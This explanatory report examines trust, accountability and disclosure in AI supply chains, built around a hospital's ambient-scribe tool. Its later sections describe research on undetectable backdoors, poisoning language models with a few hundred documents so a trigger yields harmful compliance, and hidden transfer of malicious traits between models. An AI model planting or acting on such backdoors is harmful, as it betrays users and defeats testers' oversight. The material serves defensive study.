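# Uncertainty and accountability as open problems for trust in AI systems built by many organisations

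## What does it mean for many organisations to build one AI system?

An AI supply chain is the network of organisations that contribute data, computing power, models, software or services to an AI system. Few organisations now build such a system alone. For example, one company trains a large general model, another adapts it to a particular trade, and a third builds a product around it. The customer may know only the company named in the contract. This makes it hard to judge how trustworthy the finished system is and to determine who is accountable when it fails.

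The division of labour is fairly recent. In early machine learning, according to Hopkins, Cen and colleagues (2025) in *AI Supply Chains*, a single organisation collected the data and chose, trained and tested the model. Shared datasets changed this first, because researchers could train on data that others had paid to assemble. Methods for adapting an existing model to a new task followed. General-purpose large language models (LLMs) such as OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude arrived after 2022, and a small firm can build on them without training anything from scratch. Hopkins and colleagues do not regard this fragmentation as a fault in itself, since it cuts costs and lets firms specialise.

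### One tool, six organisations

One example of an AI system built by many organisations is a tool that a hospital buys to summarise doctors' visits. These tools, often called ambient scribes, are already common. According to NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products*, they record the conversation, transcribe it and summarise it, and some also draft referral letters, assign clinical codes or write directly into the patient's record. Hopkins and colleagues illustrate their argument with an app of this kind that has four contributors, and a slightly fuller version of the example has six.

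The data supplier is furthest upstream, or closest to the system's origin. It receives raw text and recordings, cleans and labels them, and passes on a dataset. The base-model developer combines that dataset with many others to train a base model, which is a general model that others can adapt. It then passes on either the model itself or paid access to it. The datasets are now mixed together in the model. Hopkins and colleagues compare the result to a blended soup, in contrast to Lego bricks, which keep their shape and colour when taken apart.

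Next, the fine-tuning company trains the base model further for a narrower purpose, here using transcripts of consultations paired with the notes doctors wrote about them. The resulting model writes in the style of a clinical note. The cloud host receives this model and runs it on its own machines. The host has no reason to change what the model has learned, but it controls the hardware and the software around the model, and the patients' words pass through its systems. NHS England lists the customer's lack of control over data handling among the risks of externally hosted models.

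The seller turns access to the hosted model into a product by adding the recording app, the templates, the written instructions for what a summary should contain, and the connection to the hospital's record system. The hospital receives all this under one contract, decides which clinics will use the tool, and trains the staff. Each doctor is supposed to read, correct and approve the summary. At the end of the chain, the hospital passes on a note that the next doctor will probably read as fact.

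The word "chain" suggests a line, but the real shape is a network. Hopkins and colleagues model it as a directed graph *G* = (*V*, *E*). Each node in *V* is a component, such as a dataset or a model, and each edge in *E* runs from a component to whatever someone built out of it. A component's parents feed into it directly, and its ancestors include the parents' parents and so on back to the start. (Their analysis covers only models and datasets, so the cloud host would not appear in it.)

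We can use the graph to describe precisely what a participant cannot see. Suppose the seller knows its product's ancestors only up to *m* steps back. Hopkins and colleagues call any interaction between more distant ancestors a hidden interaction. If *m* = 1, the seller knows the fine-tuned model but none of that model's ancestors. If the data supplier sold overlapping recordings to the base-model developer and the fine-tuning company, the seller cannot tell. Such overlap can make a model overconfident on the shared material, and a seller unaware of it will not think to check.

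The supply chain can also contain loops. In *Unpacking Trust Dynamics in the LLM Supply Chain*, an interview study with 71 practitioners, Balayn, Yurrita and colleagues (2025) point out that a customer may give some of its data to the company that fine-tunes the model, for further training. If the hospital sends back its approved summaries, it becomes one of that company's suppliers, and a mistake that a hurried doctor overlooked can end up in the training data as an example of a good summary. One company may also fill several of the six roles, for example by both fine-tuning the model and selling the product.

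### Trust, trustworthiness and reliance

People who discuss "trust in AI" often don't specify who trusts whom, or to do what. Balayn and colleagues, who draw on organisational psychology, specify a trustor, a trustee and an activity. They define trust as the trustor's positive expectation of the trustee for that activity, in a situation where the trustor is vulnerable and uncertain. For example, a doctor may trust the tool to write up a routine blood-pressure check but not trust it with a change of medication.

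Trust in an AI system need not be trust in the tool itself. *The Many Facets of Trust in AI* (Knowles, Richards and Kroeger, 2022) separates trust in the technology from trust in the organisation behind it and from trust in wider structures, such as laws and oversight. A hospital with no opinion about the model might still buy the product because it assumes that the product is regulated. That assumption would be unreliable in England, where *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that 27 scribes were in use and none was regulated as a medical device. Knowles and colleagues also distinguish users from subjects, people such as patients whom a system affects although they do not operate it and cannot stop using it.

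*An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) is the starting point for much of this literature. It defines trust as one party's willingness to be vulnerable to another's actions, in the expectation that the other will do something that matters to the first, "irrespective of the ability to monitor or control that other party". The last condition fits the hospital rather well, because the hospital cannot watch the seller's engineers, let alone the base-model developer's.

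Mayer and colleagues argue that how trustworthy someone appears depends on ability, benevolence and integrity. Ability means competence in a specific domain, so a firm may be excellent at speech recognition but poor at summarising. Benevolence is how much the trustee wants to do good to the trustor, apart from any profit motive. Integrity means that the trustee keeps to principles the trustor finds acceptable. Each can vary without the others. Mayer and colleagues imagine a mentor who is highly skilled and known to be honest, but has no particular attachment to a junior colleague. If the junior told this mentor about a mistake, the mentor might use the information for the company's good at the junior's expense. Similarly, a seller that discovers a rare fault in its summaries may have ability and integrity but still not tell the hospital. Benevolence also takes time to judge, so Mayer and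 colleagues expect integrity to matter more early in a relationship, when the trustor has little to go on besides observation and what third parties say.

Mayer and colleagues limit their definition to an identifiable party whom the trustor perceives as acting with a will of its own. This matters for supply chains because the definition covers the seller but not a data supplier whose name the hospital has never heard, and software is at best a doubtful case. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) widens the definition so that the trustee can be a machine. It also treats trust as an attitude rather than a willingness to act, because what people do also depends on workload, self-confidence and many other factors.

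The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* describes trust as an attitude, which the trustor holds, and trustworthiness as a property of the trustee. Trustworthiness is how far a person, organisation or system deserves trust for a given task. Trust is calibrated when it matches trustworthiness. Lee and See call it overtrust when trust exceeds what a system can do, and distrust when trust falls short. In one of their examples, the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* did not intervene when the automated navigation failed, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. In another, some paper-mill operators rejected automated controllers and lost the benefits. In the hospital, a doctor who approves summaries unread may be overtrusting the tool, while one who retypes every line of a sound summary gets no benefit from a tool the hospital paid for.

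Relying on something means acting as if it will work, whether or not one trusts it. The philosopher Annette Baier, whom the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites, distinguishes trust from reliance by how people react to failure. Someone who merely relied on another is disappointed, while someone who trusted can feel betrayed. People rely on an alarm clock, for example, but don't feel betrayed when it breaks. Mayer and colleagues observe that a party may also cooperate without trust because it has no alternative, and Balayn and colleagues found this kind of reliance in the supply chains they studied. If only one scribe works with the hospital's record system, doctors may use that scribe every day even if they think poorly of it. Sales figures and usage statistics are therefore weak evidence that people trust a system, and weaker evidence that it is trustworthy.

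### Accountability, responsibility and liability

People often use "accountable" as a compliment, meaning roughly "conscientious". In *Two Concepts of Accountability*, the political scientist Mark Bovens distinguishes this virtue from accountability in a narrower sense, a mechanism through which someone can call an actor to account. The narrower sense matters here because even a perfectly conscientious seller may be answerable to no one.

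Bovens (2007), in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, describes accountability as a relation between an actor and a forum. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Bovens developed the scheme for public bodies in the European Union, but it applies fairly easily to companies. The seller could be the actor, and the forum could be a court, a regulator or the hospital's own safety board.

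Under Bovens's definition, a seller that publishes a safety report on its website is being transparent, but this is not accountability unless a particular forum can question the report. Asking doctors what they want before the launch does not count either, because accountability concerns past conduct. Consequences only have to be possible, and they can be informal or come from someone other than the forum. For example, an ombudsman with no power to punish may still obtain redress by exposing a failure to those who have that power.

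Moral responsibility concerns whether someone deserves blame or credit for what they did. An engineer at the fine-tuning company who knowingly left out every consultation in which a doctor changes course may deserve blame for the errors that follow, even if no forum ever learns of it. Liability is a legal duty to pay for or remedy a harm, and it can fall on a party that did nothing blameworthy. NHS England warns health organisations that if no one can establish which party is liable, or if the supplier lacks sufficient cover, a claim may fall back on the care provider, whose duty toward the patient is "non-delegable" (it cannot be passed to a contractor). The provider may still sue the supplier afterwards. So a hospital could end up paying for a defect that arose at a company it had never heard of, without that company explaining itself to anyone.

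### The hospital's two problems

AI scribes make errors that could hurt people. In *Her doctor's AI scribe put psychedelic mushrooms in her medical record*, Gefen (2026) reported on a patient who found a medical letter that wrongly said she had used drugs. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) give the most detail in *One note in three*. They ran the same 142 consultations, some with actors as patients and some scripted, through three commercial scribes and collected 565 notes. Of these, 31.3% contained at least one failure that held up under a deliberately adversarial review by two AI models. Many failures concerned allergies and medication. In one consultation, the clinician explicitly took back a treatment, but two of the products recorded it as given.

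A hospital reading these figures would still not know how much to trust its own tool. Fox and colleagues found verified failures in between 28% and 97% of a sample of the notes, depending on how strictly the reviewer had to judge. They also could not obtain a version identifier from any of the three products, so a buyer cannot easily tell whether its clinics now run the version they examined. The hospital can also learn little from a count of errors in finished notes about the earlier stages, such as what the base model was trained on or whether the fine-tuning company has since replaced it.

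The other problem is working out who is accountable when a summary harms someone. Suppose a doctor proposes a painkiller injection, then decides against it, but the summary records the injection as given. The next doctor reads the note and withholds pain relief. The base model may tend to miss retractions, the fine-tuning examples may have contained hardly any, or the seller's instructions may have put brevity first. The first doctor also approved the note. In an interview for the University of Cambridge's *How can we make AI supply chains more accountable?* (2023), the computer scientist Jat Singh said that each actor in such a chain can see different parts of it. The legal scholar Jennifer Cobbe said that it is difficult to identify which of them might be legally responsible. NHS England calls liability for AI products in its settings "complex and largely uncharted".

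Balayn and colleagues name uncertainty and the "accountability horizon" among the pressing issues for research on trust in these supply chains. This horizon is the point beyond which an organisation cannot see who does what. A hospital that has dealt only with the seller may be unable to see who does what beyond that seller.

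## What can a buyer find out about how a model was built?

Before trusting the scribe, the hospital would want to know where the training data for the model inside it came from, since a model trained mostly on American consultations may get British drug names wrong. It would also want to know which earlier models this one was built from, because it can inherit their faults. It would want to know what examples the fine-tuning company used, and how many of them showed a doctor changing their mind. Finally, it would want the results of safety tests and notice of every later change.

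Developers publish some of this, mostly in model cards, training-data summaries and AI bills of materials.

### Model cards, training-data summaries and AI bills of materials

A model card is a short document that a developer publishes alongside a model. Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed the format in 2019, with nine headings. "Model details" covers who built the model, when, and which version it is. "Intended use" covers the uses the developer planned for and those it rules out. "Factors" lists conditions that may affect performance, which for a scribe would include accents and background noise. "Metrics" covers how the developer measured performance, "evaluation data" and "training data" describe the datasets, and "quantitative analyses" gives the results, ideally broken down by factor. The last two headings are "ethical considerations" and "caveats and recommendations". The 2019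 format has no heading for parent models, but Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, lets developers name a base model in the card's metadata.

Developers write their own model cards, and usually nobody checks them. *When Model Release Meets Model Reuse* (Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues, 2026) reports that no one enforces complete metadata on the platforms where developers publish models. Even an accurate card can leave out what a buyer needs. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) says that cards often omit how much training data the developer filtered out, which makes it hard to compare safety methods.

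EU law requires developers of general-purpose AI models to publish a summary of their training data, and the European Commission issued a template for it in July 2025. The developer identifies itself, the model and any earlier model that it modified, and gives the types of data and their approximate size. It also describes its sources by category: public datasets, private datasets from third parties, material scraped from the web, users' data and synthetic data (generated by another AI model). For scraped material, a large developer lists the top 10% of web domains by volume. For commercially licensed data, it need only confirm that it has licences and say which types of data they cover. A final part covers how the developer respected copyright opt-outs and removed illegal content. The Commission's AI Office can check whether a developer has met the duty to publish, but is not expected by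 law to go through the training data work by work. The hospital might learn from such a summary that the developer scraped a medical forum, but not whether the data supplier had sold the same recordings to two companies in the chain.

An AI bill of materials is a machine-readable list of the models, data and software in an AI system. The idea comes from software engineering, where a similar list lets a firm find every product that contains a faulty component. One open standard, SPDX 3.0, has fields for the type of model, its training settings, how the developer prepared the data, performance metrics, known limitations, a safety risk assessment and whether the developer used sensitive personal information. Each dataset has its own fields for size, collection method and known biases. The list also records links, for example between a model and its training data, or between a model and the earlier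 model it was developed from. This is close to the graph that Hopkins and colleagues use, in a form that software can search. If every organisation in the scribe's chain supplied such a list, the hospital could follow the links back to the data supplier. Software can check that a list follows the format, but not that its contents are true.

### What the large developers disclose

The most systematic evidence on disclosure comes from the Foundation Model Transparency Index ("foundation model" is another name for a base model). The newest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company names its five largest sources of licensed data. Two team members scored each indicator independently, and the companies could contest the results. The average score was 40.69. IBM scored 95,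 while xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each.

Companies did worst on the 34 upstream indicators, which cover data, computing power and training methods. The mean was 9.2 points and the median was 6. IBM earned all 34, Midjourney and Mistral earned none, and OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI earned at most three each. On average, companies earned 31% of the points for how they acquired their data and only 15% for the data's properties, such as its size and mix of languages. Eight of the 13 companies earned nothing for data properties.

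For some of the hospital's questions, Wan and colleagues give the number of companies that disclosed an answer:

| Information | Companies disclosing it, out of 13 |
|---|---|
| Size of the training data | 5 |
| Main sources of licensed data | 1 |
| Parent models | 7 |
| Results of risk tests done before release | 4 |
| Overlap between training data and test questions | 0 |
| Log of changes to the model | 13 |

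The zero matters because a model trained on the test questions can score well by recalling the answers. A buyer who doesn't know how much the training and test data overlap can't tell how much a good score is worth. The 13 is only partly reassuring, because at least six of the companies do not disclose how they number and retire versions. A seller may read that something changed and still be unsure which version its product is using.

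The average was 58 in 2024, but the fall since then is poor evidence that companies became more secretive, because Wan and colleagues rewrote the indicators in between, keeping only nine unchanged and making several stricter. Some companies did stop disclosing things they had disclosed before, which is better evidence. AI21 Labs, for example, published its training compute and energy use in 2024 but not in 2025. Companies also cooperated less. According to *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), a summary by Stanford CRFM, the research centre that runs the project, 30% of the companies the centre approached agreed to submit reports, down from 74%.

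The scores are also dated, since they cover models from around the first half of 2025, such as OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 4, which have newer successors. A company earns a point for disclosing something specific, whether or not anyone has verified it.

Developers of open-weight models let anyone download the weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. As a group they scored higher than other developers, but three of the most influential, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta, averaged only 30. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the training-data information that the standard definition of open source requires. Disclosure also seems to depend on what a company sells and to whom. Stanford CRFM found that the four companies focused on business customers earned around five times as many upstream points as the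 rest. That is mildly encouraging for a hospital, because its seller could choose a base model from one of them.

### The people who publish and reuse models

The Index covers only base-model developers. The fine-tuning company and the seller in the hospital's chain are more like the people Ajibode and colleagues surveyed in April and May 2026. The survey included 50 producers, who had published at least one language model on Hugging Face, and 95 users, who had built such a model into software on the code-sharing site GitHub.

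Ajibode and colleagues emailed 697 producers and 1,838 users, but only 7.2% of the producers and 5.2% of the users replied. They chose some recipients at random from everyone with a public email address and others because they had been active in the previous six months. Most of the users who replied (64 of 95) came from the recently active group. With samples this small, a gap of ten percentage points between producers and users could easily be due to chance, so the overall pattern is more useful than any single figure.

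Only 27.9% of producers and 31.4% of users trace a model's lineage beyond its immediate parent, so most would miss the hidden interactions that Hopkins and colleagues describe. Producers most often cited information scattered across several sites and papers as an obstacle (54.0% of producers, 42.1% of users). Users most often cited a lack of documentation from the base model's creators (40.0% of producers, 45.3% of users). Respondents also cited overlapping adaptations that are hard to disentangle (36.0% and 24.2%), missing links between models and their parents (36.0% and 22.1%), the lack of a standard format (34.0% and 27.4%) and inconsistent names (26.0% and 23.2%).

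When producers and users check a base model, they mostly rely on the platform's tags and model cards (60.0% of producers and 40.0% of users) or the organisation's reputation (48.0% and 24.2%). Only 24.0% of producers and 14.7% of users audit the model by hand or inspect its weights, and 11.6% of users don't verify lineage at all. One producer told Ajibode and colleagues that "we often don't even know what is in the base models".

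Producers admit that their own records have gaps. Only 22.0% said that they fully document more than 80% of the models they release. Asked what stops them always or often, 64.1% named time pressure and 38.5% the technical difficulty of capturing every detail. The lack of a clear standard and a lack of demand came next, at 28.2% each. Secrecy was much rarer: 12.8% cited competition, 12.8% proprietary datasets and 10.3% proprietary details of the base model. (The percentages suggest that about 39 of the 50 producers answered this question.)

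Producers and users also disagree about where information belongs. Ajibode and colleagues found significant differences for 16 of 20 types of information. For example, 65.0% of producers put test results in a README, the introductory file of a repository, while 37.7% of users look for them in the model card. Some respondents may have used different names for the same place, because on Hugging Face the README file is the model card. Training settings provide stronger evidence of a mismatch, since 67.5% of producers describe them in the README but 42.0% of users expect a separate configuration file from which they can reproduce the training.

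Ajibode and colleagues conclude that people rarely trace lineage because the documentation is poor, not because they lack interest. Their own figures leave room for doubt, because many users apparently care more about whether a model works than where it came from. When asked to choose their three main worries about reusing a model, 42.1% of users chose performance that falls short of the developer's claims and 31.6% chose unclear documentation. Only 9.5% chose the origin of the datasets, and 6.3% chose hidden upstream models. If the documentation is too thin, users look elsewhere, run small tests or switch to another model. This is easier for a seller still developing its product than for a hospital that has already connected the scribe to its record system.

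As remedies, producers favoured standard names, strict version numbers and a visual map of each model's descent, while users favoured a compulsory model-card template and a duty to declare parent models. Neither group was enthusiastic about AI bills of materials. Some 60.0% of producers and 34.7% of users expected resistance to a compulsory SPDX profile, and 32.0% of producers and 20.0% of users expected resistance even to a tool that would generate the list automatically. One producer compared tracking every data source to counting grains of sand on a beach. Users worried that automatic tools produce incomplete or invented entries. Ajibode and colleagues think the real obstacle is missing records, because a tool can write the list after training only if someone has already recorded the history of the parent models.

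### Cursor's coding model and the House inquiry

A buyer may not even learn the name of the base model. In March 2026 Anysphere, the company behind the coding tool Cursor, released a model called Composer 2 and advertised it as a match for leading American models at a fraction of the cost. The company said it had built Composer 2 by further training a base model, which it did not name. Within hours, an independent developer examining traffic to Cursor's programming interface found an internal identifier that pointed to Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model that the Beijing company Moonshot AI had released in January. Anysphere then confirmed the origin. Semafor's *House committees probe Cursor parent, Airbnb over Chinese AI* and Nextgov's *House panels probe Airbnb, Anysphere over use of Chinese AI models* (2026) both reported that the company disclosed it only after the launch.

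A customer who read the launch announcement closely would have known that Composer 2 was built on another model, but not which one. Customers found out because Anysphere had left a name in its traffic that identified the base model. If it had used a neutral name, they might have waited much longer. It is also hard to estimate how common undisclosed base models are, because the known cases are those in which something revealed the base model.

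The US House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House Select Committee on China questioned three companies, Anysphere, Airbnb and the delivery company DoorDash, in an inquiry into Chinese open-weight models. The first finding of their report, published on 20 November 2026, is that American firms already use such models widely, but that much of this use is hard to track. In the foreword, the committees' chairmen warn that a company can download a model once, adapt it, rename it and pass it into other products without disclosing its origin.

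*US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (IANS, 2026) reports that Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on servers in the United States. One helps with about 80,000 exchanges a day between the company and its guests and hosts, and another summarises roughly 250,000 support cases and calls a day. DoorDash had spent at least $5,000 on computing and operating costs for each of 25 Chinese model families it had deployed. Yet both companies said that they had no commercial agreement with any Chinese developer and had paid none of them. A free download may not produce the contract and invoices that an ordinary purchase would. If the fine-tuning company in the hospital's chain had downloaded its base model this way, it might have no one upstream who was obliged to answer its questions.

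The report is a political document as well as an investigation. Both chairmen are Republicans, and the House Select Committee on China announced the report in a press release, *Joint Investigation Report* (2026), whose title accuses China of trying to get American companies "addicted". The report's account of how hard it is to trace a renamed model does not depend on that accusation, and would apply equally to an American or French model. Airbnb and DoorDash could tell the committees which models they ran, so the people who did not know were mainly customers and regulators.

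The committees made 12 recommendations, including an AI bill of materials, a standard for where companies source their models and a ban on Chinese models in federal contract work, according to *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026). A bill of materials would have suited the Cursor case well, because on launch day Anysphere already knew how its model was built and needed only to write it down.

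### Secret, unrecorded or unknown

If the seller tells the hospital that information about the model "is not available", this may mean that someone upstream is keeping it secret, that nobody ever recorded it, or that the seller doesn't know it. The hospital should find out which, because each problem has a different remedy.

Secrecy is the easiest problem to remedy in principle, because someone has the information and can hand it over. The hospital could require disclosure as a condition of purchase, under a confidentiality agreement if necessary. But a single hospital has little leverage over a base-model developer with which it has no contract.

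A contract cannot give a buyer records that the developer never made. Suppose the fine-tuning company never counted the consultations in which a doctor retracts a treatment, and has since deleted the transcripts. Neither the hospital nor a court could then obtain the number, and nobody could read it directly from the model. *Tracing the Data Trail* (Hohensinner, Mutlu and colleagues, 2026) explains that a model's weights do not link back to the data behind them, and that the sources themselves may change or disappear. The history therefore has to be recorded during training, and Ajibode and colleagues recommend that software capture it automatically while developers work.

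Sometimes the seller doesn't know the answer but could say who does. In Wan and colleagues' Index, a company can earn the point if it states that it lacks the information and names the party that has it. The hospital could use the same rule in its own questionnaire so that it knows whom to ask next.

In other cases, perhaps nobody in the chain knows how a model was built. Hohensinner and colleagues warn that when developers train a new model on an existing model's output, uncertainty about the existing model's data carries over to the new one. The House Homeland Security Committee reports that major Chinese developers used fraudulent accounts to collect the output of American models. If so, some products derive from American models that no model card names, and the American developers may not know which products these are.

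These studies don't show which cause is most common, because they cover different populations. Ajibode and colleagues found mostly haste and difficulty, but they surveyed people who had chosen to publish models openly, so companies with more to hide were probably under-represented. Wan and colleagues studied large commercial developers and attribute much of their non-disclosure to incentives and deliberate choice.

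### Trade secrets

Developers have real reasons to withhold some of this information. IBM told Wan and colleagues that data processing accounted for about $4 million of the $10 million cost of a Granite 3 model. A rival that could read exactly how the model was built would save part of that expense. A data licence may also forbid the developer to name the source. Disclosure creates legal risk too, since a list of training data can help copyright holders sue, and published risk tests may help injured customers do the same.

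The legal reasons justify secrecy in general less well than the commercial ones do. They explain why a company wants to stay silent, but copyright holders and injured customers have an equally strong interest in finding out. Some security worries also look overstated, since eight of the 13 companies disclosed how they protect their weights from theft. The eight include Anthropic and Google, which cite security as a reason for withholding other information.

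IBM's score shows that a company can disclose nearly everything and still sell models. Wan and colleagues think the wide spread of scores suggests that companies largely choose how open to be. But IBM was not competing to build the most capable model, so its example is weaker evidence about companies that are.

Some facts are easier for a supplier to disclose than others. The hospital doesn't need a complete training recipe, but it does need to know, for instance, whether the base-model developer and the fine-tuning company bought overlapping recordings. Each could answer that in confidence without helping a competitor much. Naming the parent model is harder because a rival that learns the name can start from the same download. But customers who don't know the name can't look up the parent's licence or its known faults, and Cursor's customers didn't know it until a stranger read the traffic.

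## Can tests or proofs make up for missing information?

A hospital that cannot find out how others built its scribe can still test it. Staff might play it a few hundred recorded consultations and compare its notes with the recordings, much as Fox and colleagues did. This works well for errors that are common in consultations like those in the sample, but badly for faults that only a rare input triggers, which someone upstream may have planted on purpose.

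### Undetectable backdoors

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a certain trigger, such as an unusual phrase. The model works normally on all other inputs, so it can score as well on tests as a model without a backdoor. Casper and colleagues warn that models with complex supply chains are more exposed to backdoors, because a single participant can introduce the harmful behaviour.

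Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a dishonest trainer can plant a backdoor that no practical test will find. In their example, a bank pays an outside company to train a model that approves or rejects loans. The bank can easily check the model's accuracy on its own records, but the company has kept a secret key that lets it slightly alter any application, perhaps in the last digits of the amount requested, so that the model approves it.

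Honest training produces a classifier *h*, which answers 1 or −1. The dishonest trainer produces a classifier *g* and a key. For any input *x*, anyone with the key can quickly compute a nearly identical input *x′* for which *g*(*x′*) = −*g*(*x*). The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient algorithm can tell *g* from *h*. An algorithm is efficient if its running time grows no faster than a polynomial in the size of the classifier.

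The trainer can plant such a backdoor in any classifier if the tester, like the hospital, can only submit inputs and read the answers. Goldwasser and colleagues do this with digital signatures, which are codes that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. They add a component that looks for a valid signature inside the input and overrides the normal answer when it finds one. A tester would have to forge a signature to find even one input on which the original and backdoored classifiers differ. The proof assumes only that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse.

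A tester who can read the weights might notice the extra component. Goldwasser and colleagues give another construction that stays hidden even when the tester can inspect all the weights and training data, but it works for far fewer models. It applies to networks with a single hidden layer whose first set of weights the trainer draws at random. The dishonest trainer runs the prescribed algorithm on the prescribed data, but draws those weights from a distribution that only looks random. To detect this, a tester would have to solve mathematical problems that cryptographers believe to be hard.

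Both theorems concern classifiers, whereas a scribe writes text. The construction that survives inspection also differs greatly from ordinary practice, in which companies train all of a large model's weights after the random start. Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether this kind of backdoor would survive that training. The signature-based kind is harder to dismiss, because most natural versions of it persist when someone else trains the model further. A fine-tuning company therefore can't count on its own training to remove a backdoor in the base model.

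### Poisoned training data

An attacker may only need to slip documents into the data that someone else will use to train the model. Attackers can do this by changing pages on the public web.

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) measured how many documents it takes to poison a model. They trained 72 language models from scratch, in four sizes from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (weights), and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. The documents were meant to make the model write gibberish after a trigger phrase, a harmless behaviour that is easy to measure. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

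Earlier research had assumed that an attacker must control a fixed share of the data, such as 0.1%. For the largest models, that would be about 260 million tokens (word fragments). The 250 documents came to about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of the total. If the number of documents needed is almost constant, a larger training set offers no protection and gives an attacker more places to insert them.

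Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning. They trained Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests that were followed by a trigger. The model still refused requests without the trigger, and it usually refused those followed by a similar-looking phrase. A tester who guessed the trigger almost correctly would probably see nothing wrong.

These experiments have limits. Making a model produce gibberish is a cruder effect than making it give the wrong dose for one drug, and 13 billion parameters is small compared with leading models. In a separate experiment, where the trigger made a model switch from English to German, further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor. The speed varied with how the poisoned documents had been mixed in, but Souly and colleagues had too few cases to explain why.

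A defender who has already seen a backdoor at work has better prospects. In *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, Kaneko (2026) proves that an attacker who relies only on the labels of poisoned examples cannot keep the trigger rule secret the way a cryptographic key is secret. If training on *m* labelled examples teaches the model the rule, a defender with *m* examples, each marked by whether it sets off the backdoor, can recover the rule by running the same training procedure. If the rule were too hard to learn this way, the model could not have learned it either. Kaneko's experiments on four language models of 7 to 9 billion parameters agreed with the proof.

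But this defender needs the model's weights and inputs that trigger the backdoor. Such inputs usually come from deliberate attack exercises or incident investigations. Kaneko's result is therefore more useful to a supplier cleaning up after an attack than to a hospital deciding whether to buy.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

A model can also inherit a fault that nobody intended. Developers often train one model, the student, on text written by another model, the teacher. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2026) found in *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* that the student can pick up a trait of the teacher even when the text has no visible connection with that trait. They call this effect subliminal learning.

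In the main experiment, the researchers instructed a teacher model to favour owls and then had it continue lists of numbers. They kept only the correctly formatted numbers and fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same model, the student, on them. When asked for its favourite animal, the original model named the owl 12% of the time, and the student more than 60%.

In a more worrying version, the teacher was a copy of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 fine-tuned on insecure code, a kind of training that also makes a model give malicious answers on unrelated subjects. Cloud and colleagues removed 34 numbers with bad associations, such as 666, from this teacher's lists. The student still gave malicious answers to about 10% of neutral questions, roughly ten times the rate of students with harmless teachers. When they instead used worked solutions to school mathematics problems, and filtered out wrong answers and any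 sign of malice, about 8% of the student's answers were malicious, against less than 1% for the comparison students.

Cloud and colleagues also prove a theorem that helps explain the effect. Suppose teacher and student start from the same weights, and the teacher takes one small training step, *t*. If the student then takes a small step *s* towards imitating the teacher's outputs, *s* · *t* ≥ 0, so the student never moves against the teacher's step and almost always moves partly along it.

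For a squared-error measure, the reason is simple. Let the matrix *J* describe how the outputs respond to small changes in the weights, and let *t* be the difference between the teacher's weights and the student's. Their outputs then differ by about *Jt*, and the student's step is proportional to *J*ᵀ*Jt*. The dot product of that step with *t* is proportional to |*Jt*|², which cannot be negative. The inputs enter this calculation only through *J*, so they need not relate to owls. However, the theorem gives only the direction of a small step, not how strong the trait will become.

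The theorem requires a shared starting point, and the experimental results are mostly consistent with this. Cloud and colleagues found no reliable transfer between different base models, except between GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, which reportedly share a starting point. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports no transfer of three animal preferences between the open models OLMo and Qwen in either direction. But both results come from experiments with number lists. According to *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026), Aden-Ali and colleagues found that ordinary language can carry a trait between models of different architectures. This finding is more relevant to a scribe, because its training examples are written notes.

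Researchers disagree about how robust the effect is. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, attribute it to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small add-on and leaves the original weights alone. In the open models they studied, the effect disappeared when they trained all the weights. They could not examine OpenAI's fine-tuning service, where Cloud and colleagues got their most consistent results, because OpenAI doesn't publish its method.

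Nief and colleagues also found that the effect depends heavily on the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before a user's request. They fine-tuned one student with a prompt that called it ChatGPT. Under that prompt, its answers mentioned the wolf, its teacher's favourite, 97.9% of the time. Under a prompt that called it Qwen, the figure was 0.9%. They conclude that the effect is fragile, and an accidental trait may fade once a seller writes its own instructions. But a tester who examined this student only under the Qwen prompt would have found almost no sign of the trait.

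A tester may also look for the wrong trait, because *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that a student can pick up a trait that is related to its teacher's but not the same. The fine-tuning company has better options than the hospital. If it uses one model to write practice consultations for another, it can choose models with different origins. It could also paraphrase the text, since *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) notes that paraphrasing destroys the hidden signal. And it can inspect its own changes to the weights. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) identifies acquired traits from such changes without access to the training data. Cloud and colleagues conclude that safety evaluations may need to examine where models and data came from as well as how the models behave.

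### Does one model descend from another?

If a supplier will not name the parent of its model, comparing the model's weights with those of other models may reveal it. Training normally starts from random weights, and some trace of them remains after later training. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu and colleagues, 2025) uses these traces to test whether two models began from the same random weights. Given some assumptions about how the developers trained the models, the test yields an exact *p*-value, the probability that two unrelated models would look at least this similar. Zhu and colleagues compared all 210 pairs among 21 open-weight models and correctly identified every related pair.

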